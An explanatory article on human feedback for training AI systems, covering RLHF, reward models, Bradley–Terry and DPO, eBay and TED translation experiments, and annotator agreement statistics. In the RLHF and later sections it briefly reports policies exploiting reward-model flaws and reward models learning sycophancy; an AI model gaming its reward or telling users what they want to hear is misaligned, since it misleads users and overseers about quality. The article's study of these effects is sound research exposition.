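# Human feedback as a training signal: feedback interfaces, annotator expertise and noisy judgments

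## How human judgments become a training signal

In machine learning, human feedback means people's judgments of a system's outputs, which developers use to train the system. A person might pick the better of two chatbot answers, or give a machine translation four points out of five. Training on many thousands of such judgments pushes the system towards outputs that people like. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a second model to predict the judgments, then train the system to produce outputs that score well on those predictions. OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, and RLHF has since become a standard part of building chatbots. The people who supply the judgments are usually called annotators, whether they are crowd workers, trained contractors, specialists or ordinary users clicking a thumbs-up.

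Some tasks need no annotators because a program can check the output, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or running code against tests. Much of what people want from a system can't be checked this way. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. There is no right answer to look up, but training still needs a number to raise or lower. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that nobody can write a loss function (the formula whose value training reduces) for what people want from an answer, so training uses their judgments instead.

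### Judging an output and writing one

Developers could instead ask people to write good outputs and train the system to imitate them. Most do this as a first stage, called supervised fine-tuning. It is expensive because the writers have to be good at the task. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) gives the example of translation, where correct outputs require trained translators. The paper also illustrates how few of the possible outputs written examples can include. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a length of 100, there are 30,000^100 possible outputs. Perhaps only one is correct when the task is to turn a question into a database query. In translation many are correct, but a translator writes just one of them. A judgment, by contrast, can apply to any output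 the system produces.

Judging an output is also usually less work than writing one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that safety, tone or creativity are hard to capture in a single "correct" response, while comparing two candidates is often easy. The standard explanation is that a writer has to search a vast number of possible outputs for a good one, while a judge already has an output to assess. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects this with the old distinction in cognitive science between recall and recognition, as when someone cannot remember a name but can pick it from a list.

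The gap between judging and writing is useful because a judge can be used to produce good outputs by generating candidates, testing each one and keeping the best. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes this point and adds the qualification that matters most for human feedback: when the test is an impression of quality rather than an exact check, selection raises the expected quality of the output but doesn't guarantee that any particular output is good.

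Judging is not always easier than writing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) observes that writing gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, since the writer needs only one of them, while a judge may have to deal with any borderline case. For example, a writer asked for two networks of points and lines that differ in structure can simply give them different numbers of lines, but a judge who receives two large networks with equal numbers of both may find it very hard to tell whether they differ. Long factual answers can also be harder to judge than to write. A chatbot can produce a page of medical advice in seconds, but an annotator might need hours and medical training to check every claim in it. Assuming that judging is easier is therefore much riskier for facts the annotator doesn't know than for a poem about a goldfish.

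A judgment also contains less information than a written example. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a comparison is only better than the alternatives shown, and every answer shown may be wrong.

### Ratings, comparisons and bandit feedback

A rating, also called cardinal feedback, is a score that an annotator gives to one output on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. A pairwise comparison, or preference label, is a choice of the better of two outputs for the same input. Some interfaces combine the two by asking how much better the winner is. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale running from "A is far better" to "B is far better", with no midpoint, so ties were impossible. Developers commonly discard the degree of preference before training and keep only which output won.

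Ordinary users mostly supply bandit feedback, which is a judgment of only the output that the system showed. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, because a gambler who pulls one arm learns only what that arm paid. Kreutzer and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect anything else from people using a chatbot or a commercial translation service, who want an answer and won't rate ten versions of it. If a user gives a translation two points out of five, the developers know that this translation was poor, but not which of the other 30,000^100 candidates the system should have shown. Deployed systems make the problem worse by normally showing only their most likely output, so the logs contain few judgments of anything else.

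A comparison covers one more output than a rating does, but it only records which one the annotator preferred. It doesn't show whether both are excellent or both are terrible.

### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF starts from a language model already trained on a large body of text and, usually, on written examples. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that turns inputs into outputs. Developers first give the policy a set of prompts and sample two or more outputs for each. They prefer to sample from the current model or a closely related one, because models phrase things differently and judgments of another model's outputs may be of little use for evaluating this one's.

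Annotators then judge the samples. Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a public collection of such judgments. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, said that political positions can change, and recommended checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. Only the prompt, the two texts and the winner go on to the next stage. The data doesn't record whether the annotator cared about the name, the careful tone or the extra length.

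Next comes the reward model, a model that developers fit to the judgments so that it predicts how people would score a new output. They typically take a language model, remove its last layer and put in one that produces a single number. Since annotators supplied choices and not numbers, something has to connect the two, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

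$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that an annotator prefers A to B is 50%. If A scores 1 point more than B, it is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. This is true whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100, so a reward model's score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula, by maximising the average of $\log P(\text{winner preferred to loser})$ over all the comparisons.

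The formula treats disagreement among annotators as evidence that the two responses are close in quality. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1, and it would be larger if fewer had chosen B. That estimate is sensible when A is slightly better, but wrong when A is far better and a quarter of the annotators were not paying attention. The labels alone don't show which case applies.

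A deeper objection is that people may not have hidden scores at all. The classical justification for representing preferences by a single number is a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which requires, among other things, that preferences be transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C). Lambert argues that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences change during labelling, depend on context and framing, are sometimes circular, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one. A single number is convenient for optimisation and can still be useful, but a good fit to the comparisons doesn't prove that it measures anything in particular.

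Finally developers train the policy. It generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Left alone, this process tends to find outputs that score well because of flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] \;-\; \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

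Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the output of the policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. It makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the reward model's score for an output with how much training has changed that output's probability.

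The policy is trained on the reward model's scores, and the reward model is trained on annotators' choices, which are themselves a stand-in for quality. Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy at predicting choices "a proxy for a proxy". The reward score rises almost automatically during training because the algorithm works to raise it. A system has improved only if it does better on a measure independent of the feedback, such as a comparison with professional translations or the verdict of specialists whose judgments were not used in training.

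### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. Reliability is how closely judgments repeat when the same annotator, or another one, judges the same item again. A kitchen scale that shows 480, 510 and 495 grams for the same bag of flour is unreliable. Validity is how well judgments measure the quality they are supposed to measure. A teacher who marks essays by their length is reliable, because she will give the same marks next week and a colleague with the same habit will match them, but her marks are not a valid measure of how well the essays argue.

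Researchers usually report reliability as an agreement coefficient, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Validity is harder to measure because it requires some view of quality that doesn't come from the judgments. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *JudgmentBench* that high agreement on legal work may only mean that annotators have settled on the same surface cues. Court results aren't much help in measuring quality either, since a strong brief can lose on bad facts.

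They got round the problem by creating the differences in quality themselves. They took 30 realistic legal tasks, prompted one language model to write a version of each at three intended levels of quality, and had practising lawyers judge the results both by pairwise comparison and by rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached. Comparisons recovered the intended order far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is the intended order and 0 is no relation to it. Comparing also took less than half the time. The gap was much smaller for single judgments, where comparisons favoured the intended winner 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%, against the 50% expected by chance. The "true" order is only as good as the prompts that created it, and other rubrics might have done better. Still, the result is evidence about validity, which agreement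 among the lawyers could not have provided.

Comparisons that were individually right only two times in three also produced a strikingly good ranking when pooled. Pooling reduces random error, the mistakes that differ from judgment to judgment and tend to cancel, but not shared error, the mistakes that many annotators make in the same direction. Suppose ten people with stopwatches time a 100-metre sprint from the finish line. Each presses the button a little early or a little late, and averaging the ten times cuts the typical error by a factor of √10, or about three. But if all ten start their watches at the sound of the gun instead of its flash, every watch starts about 0.3 seconds late, because the sound takes that long to reach them. The average is then about 0.3 seconds too short, and adding more timers doesn't correct it.

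Some errors in human feedback are random, such as stray clicks, and enough extra labels can largely make up for them. But annotators can also share a bias, such as a taste for long or flattering answers. The reward model learns this bias as if it were quality, and the bias can even raise the agreement coefficient.

### Human judgments in 2026

Human judgments used to be the only practical reward for open-ended tasks, but developers now have alternatives. For mathematics and code, they use automatically checked answers, or "verifiable rewards". For tasks without an answer key, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the spread of rubric rewards, in which an AI judge assesses a response against explicit criteria and a program combines the results into a score. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that requests five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition, where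 "Includes exactly five distinct artifacts" is a hard rule and engaging language is a softer principle. AI judges can also replace annotators in pairwise comparisons.

Cost explains much of the change. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, and one from an AI model less than a cent. He also repeats a rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. In the terms above, people make more random errors and AI judges make more shared ones. The claim that human data has low bias needs qualifying. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that reward models "trained on millions of human preference judgments" can pick up labelling artifacts and habits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

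Developers differ in how they use human judgments. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it dropped the conventional reward model. Rule-based checks handle the tasks that are easy to verify, and the policy itself judges the rest, guided by rubrics and "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Anthropic still lists preference selection among its crowd workers' jobs, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). According to Lambert, leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and some research favours sending the hard cases to people and most others to AI judges.

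Rubrics and AI judges mostly move human judgment to a different stage rather than remove it. Someone still has to decide what belongs in the rubric and whether the AI judge's scores match what competent people think. The legal experiment gives some reason for caution, because Yang and colleagues found that comparisons had the same advantage over rubrics when AI models did the judging. Outsiders can't easily establish how much of a current model's behaviour comes from human labels because, Lambert writes, as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods that produced it.

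## Two translation experiments that followed feedback from the screen to the trained system

Researchers connected with Heidelberg University published two experiments that tracked human feedback from the rating screen to the trained system. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried to improve a translation system with star ratings from eBay shoppers, but the ratings were useless. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked students to judge translations of TED talks and got a small improvement.

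Both experiments measured whether the judgments were reliable, whether a reward model could learn from them (their learnability), and whether the system then translated better. Measuring all three is unusual, so the experiments are still worth describing in detail even though their translation models are long obsolete. In 2020, Kreutzer and colleagues pointed out that well-known studies of training on pairwise comparisons had not evaluated how reliable the comparisons were.

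### How BLEU scores a translation

Both experiments measured improvement mainly with BLEU, which compares a system's output with a translation written by a person, called the reference. BLEU counts how many of the output's words also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that match, then

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \text{BP} \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

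where BP, the brevity penalty, is below 1 if the output is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the reference is "The train leaves at nine tomorrow morning" and the system writes "The train departs at nine tomorrow morning". The translation is perfectly good, but it matches six of the seven words, four of the six word pairs, two of the five triples and one of the four quadruples, so its BLEU score is 49. "The train stops at nine tomorrow morning" is wrong and also scores 49. Such errors partly average out over a test set of a thousand sentences or more, but BLEU still measures similarity to one person's wording.

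The eBay study also reports the translation edit rate (TER), the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, as a percentage of the reference's length. A lower TER is better.

### Star ratings from eBay shoppers

eBay translated the titles of English listings for its Spanish-speaking customers. A shopper who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the original and five stars, with the instruction "rate this translation". Nothing explained what three or four stars meant. eBay collected 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles this way. About two thirds of the titles had only one rating, and the researchers averaged the ratings of the rest.

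Shoppers gave five stars to 40,064 of the titles (58%). To find out what the stars measured, the researchers asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 of the titles using written definitions of each score. The experts barely agreed with one another, with a kappa (an agreement coefficient) of 0.12, and their average scores were uncorrelated with the shoppers' (rank correlation −0.05). Three more annotators then judged whether they agreed with each of 2,000 shopper ratings. By majority vote they accepted only 42.3%, mostly the high ones. On this yes-or-no question, the annotators agreed with one another much more than the experts had, with a kappa of 0.45.

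The data doesn't establish that the experts were right and the shoppers wrong. One listing offered bush beans in three varieties, including Purple King and Green Top Crop. The translation left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" to the end of the title, which lost the name Purple King. Shoppers gave it one star, with some justification, while the experts' ratings averaged 4.66. Many listing titles are also strings of keywords rather than sentences, so it is hard for anyone to say what a good translation would be.

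Kreutzer and colleagues note that the product, its picture or a shopper's general satisfaction with the purchase could have affected the stars given to a translation, and that some shoppers may have rated maliciously.

The researchers then trained a model on the ratings. The starting model had learned from 2.7 million sentence pairs, none of them product titles, and scored 28.38 BLEU on a test set of titles. One training method raised the probability of each translation in eBay's logs according to its stars, and the resulting model scored 28.19. The researchers then shuffled the stars, so that each translation had some other translation's rating, and trained again. The score was again 28.19, so with this method the real ratings were no more useful than random ones.

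A reward model trained on the star ratings didn't help. Its predictions correlated at only about 0.1 with shoppers' ratings of titles it hadn't seen. The same kind of model reached almost 0.9 when the researchers replaced the stars with artificial scores calculated from reference translations. Training the translation system with the star-based model left BLEU at 28.41 and worsened TER from 57.6 to 64.3, while the *predicted* rating rose from 53.9 to 55.4. The reward model had overrated translations with serious faults, and training pushed the system toward them.

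The training methods themselves were probably not at fault. With the artificial scores as feedback, the first method reached 30.19 BLEU and the reward-model method 31.11, while shuffled scores again produced no improvement (28.20). This was an easy test, since BLEU supplied both the feedback and the final grade, but it shows that the methods could learn from a clean signal about product titles.

The model improved much more when the researchers ignored the star ratings and trained it to imitate all the logged translations as if they were correct, which raised BLEU to 34.47. Using only the five-star translations gave 34.35, and a random selection of the same size gave 34.16, but these differences were not statistically significant. The model had benefited from seeing what translated product titles look like. Without the random selection as a control, the six-point gain from the five-star translations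 would have seemed to come from user feedback.

### Clicks and search queries

eBay's logs contained another kind of feedback, which shoppers gave without meaning to. When someone typed a search in Spanish, eBay translated it into English, found matching products and showed their titles in Spanish. If the shopper clicked on one, the researchers had a Spanish query and a translated title that should both describe the same product. They removed the cases where translation had left the query unchanged, or where the original title contained almost none of the translated query's words. This left 164,065 examples, 15% of the original collection.

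They scored each clicked title by how much of the shopper's own wording it contained:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{number of query words that appear in the translated title}}{\text{number of words in the query}}$$

The paper's printed formula divides by the title's length, but its worked example uses the version above. In that example, a shopper searched for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock. The translated title contained "bicicleta" but used "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock, so recall was 0.5. This feedback is more informative than a star rating because it shows which word could be improved.

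The researchers trained the model to imitate the clicked titles while rewarding it for each word that matched the query, counting near matches to allow for misspellings. They needed the imitation because a model trained on the matches alone would have learned to output only the query.

| What the model learned from | BLEU | Query recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.38 | 46.0 |
| Star ratings | 28.19 | not reported |
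| Shuffled star ratings | 28.19 | not reported |
| Star-rated titles, ignoring the stars | 34.47 | 62.9 |
| Clicked titles, ignoring the queries | 34.39 | 63.2 |
| Clicked titles and matching query words | 34.52 | 68.1 |

The final model gained 6.1 BLEU points over the starting model, which the paper presents as a success for implicit feedback, but 6.0 of those points came from imitating the clicked titles. The queries added only about 0.1 BLEU points, though they also reduced TER from 47.9 to 46.9. Their clearest effect was on recall, which rose to 68.1%, above the 65.3% of the eBay system whose translations the model was imitating. Because training rewarded this kind of match, the higher recall is weaker evidence of better translation than it looks. It may still matter for a shop, because customers look for the words they typed.

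Some translations improved and others got worse. For a set of make-up brushes, the starting model produced "galletas de maquillaje" ("make-up biscuits"). The trained model wrote "brochas", the word shoppers use, but it also translated the cosmetic called foundation as "fundación", the word for a charitable foundation.

Chatbot developers can collect similar signals when users copy, like or share an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) models a copy as depending on both whether the user liked the answer and whether they bothered to act. Suppose 60 of 100 users like an answer and 3 of them copy it. A developer who treats silence as dislike will be wrong about 57 of the 97 users who do nothing. Complaints are ambiguous too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) looks for feedback in users' follow-up messages, and has to consider whether an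 unhappy reply reflects a bad answer, a badly written prompt or the model's refusal to help.

### Students rate and compare TED talks

The eBay study had shown that large amounts of poor feedback could fail completely. The TED study tried a small amount of more careful feedback. The researchers translated German sentences from TED talks into English with two models, one general and one adapted to TED talks. They picked 400 sentences whose two translations were similar in length but differed as much as possible in estimated quality. Sixteen university students, all fluent or native speakers of both languages, rated the resulting 800 translations from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen others saw the same translations in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". The researchers repeated some items in different sessions to check whether each person's judgments were consistent.

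Agreement between annotators was about equally low on both screens. Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement coefficient, was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Part of the disagreement over ratings came from people using the scale differently, as when one student's 3 means the same as another's 4. The researchers corrected for this by standardizing the scores:

$$z = \frac{\text{rating} - \text{the annotator's average rating}}{\text{standard deviation of the annotator's ratings}}$$

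After standardizing, alpha for ratings rose to 0.28. Comparisons offer no equivalent correction.

Students were somewhat more consistent with themselves when comparing translations than when rating them (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few people the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also found comparing slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 out of 10 for ease, against 4.8 for rating. Raters struggled to weigh different kinds of error, especially in long sentences with one serious mistake. Comparing was hard when the two translations were nearly the same. One pair differed only in whether retirement plans "offered the people something" or "offered people anything" between two and 59 funds, and the students split almost evenly.

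The researchers fitted one reward model to the standardized ratings and another, using the Bradley–Terry formula, to the comparisons. They tested each on 1,314 new translations by correlating its scores with TER. Lower TER is better, so a useful reward model's scores should correlate negatively with it. The correlation was −0.22 for the ratings model and −0.13 for the comparisons model. Both correlations are weak, but the ratings model was clearly better.

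The final step was to train the general translation model against each reward model. BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons. Training directly on the 800 rated translations, without a reward model, reached 27.5. A reward model can score new translations as the system produces them, while the direct method reuses the same 800.

These numbers don't establish that ratings are generally better than comparisons. The researchers also trained both reward models on artificial judgments calculated from reference translations, and the model trained on comparisons was just as weak (−0.13), so careless students can't fully explain the result. But the artificial comparisons were flawed too, because the researchers fed sentence scores between 0 and 1 into the Bradley–Terry formula, which gave a perfect translation only a 73% probability of beating a worthless one.

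### Why better agreement did not improve the translations

To reduce noise in the feedback, the researchers then kept only the 8 of 16 raters who contradicted themselves least. This raised agreement substantially, from an alpha of 0.28 to 0.51, but the reward model's correlation barely changed, from −0.22 to −0.23, and BLEU stayed at 28.1.

One likely reason is that the reward model learned from averages. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychometrics, estimates how reliable an average of $k$ annotators is when the agreement between individuals is $\alpha$:

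$$\text{reliability of the average} = \frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

If every student judged every item, the average of 16 students' ratings, with an alpha of 0.28, has a reliability of 0.86. Keeping only eight of the students raised alpha to 0.51, but the reliability of the average rises only to 0.89. Averaging had therefore already cancelled most of the random error, and dropping half the students removed useful judgments along with the bad ones. For comparisons, keeping only the 5 most consistent of 14 students raised alpha to 0.39, but by the same calculation the reliability of the average falls from about 0.81 to 0.76. The reward model trained on comparisons did get slightly worse after filtering.

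Nor does choosing self-consistent annotators guarantee more valid judgments.

A reward model trained on artificial scores for the same 800 translations raised BLEU to 28.2, only 0.1 more than the students' ratings did. When the system could get an artificial score for every translation it produced, BLEU reached 32.5. This suggests that the students' errors limited the system much less than having judgments of only 800 translations did. Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that reliable feedback leads to better reward models and so to better translations. The comparison with eBay fits that conclusion, but in the TED experiment, more feedback would probably have helped more than cleaner feedback.

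Agreement among the students in the TED study wasn't much higher than among the eBay experts, although the two coefficients aren't strictly comparable. But the TED study collected many judgments of each translation, while most eBay titles had only one. Its annotators were also fluent and had agreed to do the task, and they judged ordinary sentences. Any of these differences could explain why the TED experiment worked and the eBay one didn't.

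### How much the TED gain means

A gain after training doesn't prove that the feedback caused it. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues trained a translation model with a meaningful reward, and BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output the same reward, which contains no information about quality, BLEU rose to 30.72. They suspected that training had mostly raised the probability of words that were already likely.

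The TED study had no such control. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) later ran one in a very similar setting in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, adapting a general German–English model to TED talks. A constant reward left BLEU at 20.35, while informative rewards raised it by up to 6.7 points. This is good evidence that this kind of training responds to the reward when the model has something new to learn. However, the rewards in that experiment were BLEU scores, not human judgments.

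The students' feedback was only part of the training data for the TED reward models. To prevent overfitting, the researchers added 90,000 translations from outside the TED talks, with scores calculated from references, and drew about four fifths of the training examples from them. The paper reports no run with the added translations alone, so the students' share of the 1.1-point gain is unknown.

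The size of the gain is also hard to interpret. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared BLEU differences with human verdicts on 6,530 pairs of translation systems. When one system led by 1.06 points, people agreed that it was better about 65% of the time. A 2-point lead matched the human verdict about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, as in the TED study, and 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that even among system pairs 3 to 5 points apart, human judges considered about a quarter to be similar in quality. The TED gain also appeared on two other automatic metrics, but those use the same references, and neither 2018 study asked people to judge the final translations.

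Human reference translations have since become less reliable for judging machine translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined evaluations in which experts marked errors in both human references and machine translations. In 2022 and 2023 the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs, but in 2024 it ranked first in none of three. WMT, the main annual machine translation competition, now uses human judges. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes professional annotators assessing translations from systems that included large language models. WMT's plans (2026) called for human evaluation of all but obviously broken systems, no preliminary automatic ranking, and no human reference for many language pairs. Anyone repeating the 2018 experiments today would need people to evaluate the trained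 system as well as to provide the training feedback.

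## How the reliability of judgments is measured

A kappa of 0.12 for eBay's experts and an alpha of 0.23 for the students who rated TED talks both sound low, but it is hard to judge how low without knowing the formulas. The formulas also show that developers cannot tell from agreement alone how often annotators are right, or whether people who disagree have made mistakes or want different things.

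### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{items with matching labels}}{\text{all items}}$$

Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so raw agreement flatters everyone. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

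$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that $P_e$, the agreement expected by chance, is calculated from how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose two annotators compare pairs of answers and each picks the left answer half the time. By chance they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the pairs. If they actually agree on 73%, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.46, which means their agreement is 46% of the way from chance to perfect.

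Suppose two annotators label answers as safe or unsafe, each says "safe" 90% of the time, and they agree on 85% of the answers. Chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.17. Out of 200 answers, each annotator calls 20 unsafe, but only 5 answers are called unsafe by both. If the goal is to find unsafe answers, kappa therefore describes their reliability better than the 85% agreement rate does.

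Kappa can stop being informative when labels are even more lopsided. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two people agreed on 13 of 14 items, but kappa was 0 because nearly all the scores were identical. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently, is more stable in such cases. The raw counts show whether a low kappa means that annotators can't recognise the rare cases or that there were hardly any to recognise.

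### Alpha and the intraclass correlation

Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, if the labels were shuffled across items. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For categories, it is usually 0 if two labels match and 1 if they differ. For ratings, it is often the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. The TED students' 0.23 means that their ratings of the same translation disagreed 77% as much as expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which suits feedback data because few annotators see every item.

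For numerical ratings, researchers can also use the intraclass correlation (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) depends on the items as well as the annotators, so comparing ICCs across datasets is risky. If the items' underlying scores and the noise in the annotators' ratings both have a variance of 100, the ICC is 0.5. If the same annotators rate items whose underlying scores have a variance of 400, with the same amount of noise, the ICC rises to 0.8.

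The ICC has several versions. An annotator who subtracts ten points from every rating lowers the "absolute agreement" version but not the "consistency" version. Consistency is usually the relevant one if the developers plan to standardise each person's ratings before training, as the TED researchers did.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Papers on preference data often report only raw agreement between pairs of annotators. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) collects some of these figures: 73–77% for comparing summaries, 63% for judging which chatbot answer is more helpful or harmless, and 60% for music. Annotators' accuracy can be higher than their agreement rate. If two annotators choosing between two answers are equally accurate, do better than chance and make errors independently, 63% agreement implies that each is right about 75% of the time.

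Suppose every comparison has a right answer, each annotator finds it with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For annotators who do better than chance, this gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times \text{agreement} - 1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 73% implies that each annotator is right about 84% of the time, and agreement of 63% implies about 75%. Annotators could therefore each be right most of the time even if they disagree on more than a third of the comparisons.

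These figures are best read as upper limits, because errors are rarely independent. Some comparisons are harder than others, for a start. If equally skilled annotators have a different chance $p_i$ of being right on each item, with an average of $\bar p$, the agreement becomes

$$\text{agreement} = \bar p^{\,2} + (1-\bar p)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The last term raises agreement without raising accuracy. Suppose annotators all judge half the comparisons correctly because they are obvious, and guess at random on the other half. They then agree 75% of the time, from which the simple formula implies an accuracy of 85%, but their actual accuracy is 75%.

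When annotators make the same errors, their agreement overstates their accuracy. Suppose that in one comparison out of five the worse answer is long and confident, and everyone picks it. On the remaining comparisons, annotators are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. Two annotators then agree on 74% of all comparisons, which would imply an accuracy of 85% if all their errors were independent, but their real accuracy is 64%.

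*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes into categories of violence. They worked hard to reach high agreement and succeeded, with a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coders had applied the definitions consistently, but few viewers would accept the result.

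### How many annotators are enough

Developers who collect several judgments of each item usually train on the combination, so they need to know how reliable the combination is. Averaging $k$ ratings leaves the differences between items alone and divides the noise variance by $k$. Making that change in the ICC produces the Spearman–Brown formula, used earlier on the TED ratings:

$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

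Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula for the reliability of averaged ratings on a well-known set of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They collected two rounds of 13 new ratings per pair and compared the averages from each round. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.57, and averages of 13 had a reliability of 0.94. The formula's predictions closely matched the measured reliability as more ratings were averaged, even when calculated from only two ratings per pair. Wong and Paritosh complain that researchers often publish the reliability of single ratings for datasets that are used in averaged form, which makes the data look much less reliable than it is. They recommend publishing both figures, and note that no equivalent formula exists for majority votes.

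Broukhim and colleagues applied this approach to chatbot answers. They took 100 conversations from PRISM, each with two candidate answers, and had 94 people rate the answers from 1 to 100. Some participants read them and others heard a synthetic voice. Each answer received about nine ratings in each format. The ICC for a single annotator was 0.31 for audio and 0.24 for text, and the formula gives the rest:

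| Annotators per answer | Reliability, audio | Reliability, text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Under a common convention, set out in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. By that standard, three or four annotators per answer give moderate reliability. About nine give good reliability for audio and nearly good reliability for text, though the difference between audio and text was not statistically significant. *PainterBench* (2026) rearranges the formula to find the number of annotators needed for a reliability of 0.75, which is $3(1-\rho)/\rho$, rounded up. This gives 7 for audio and 10 for text.

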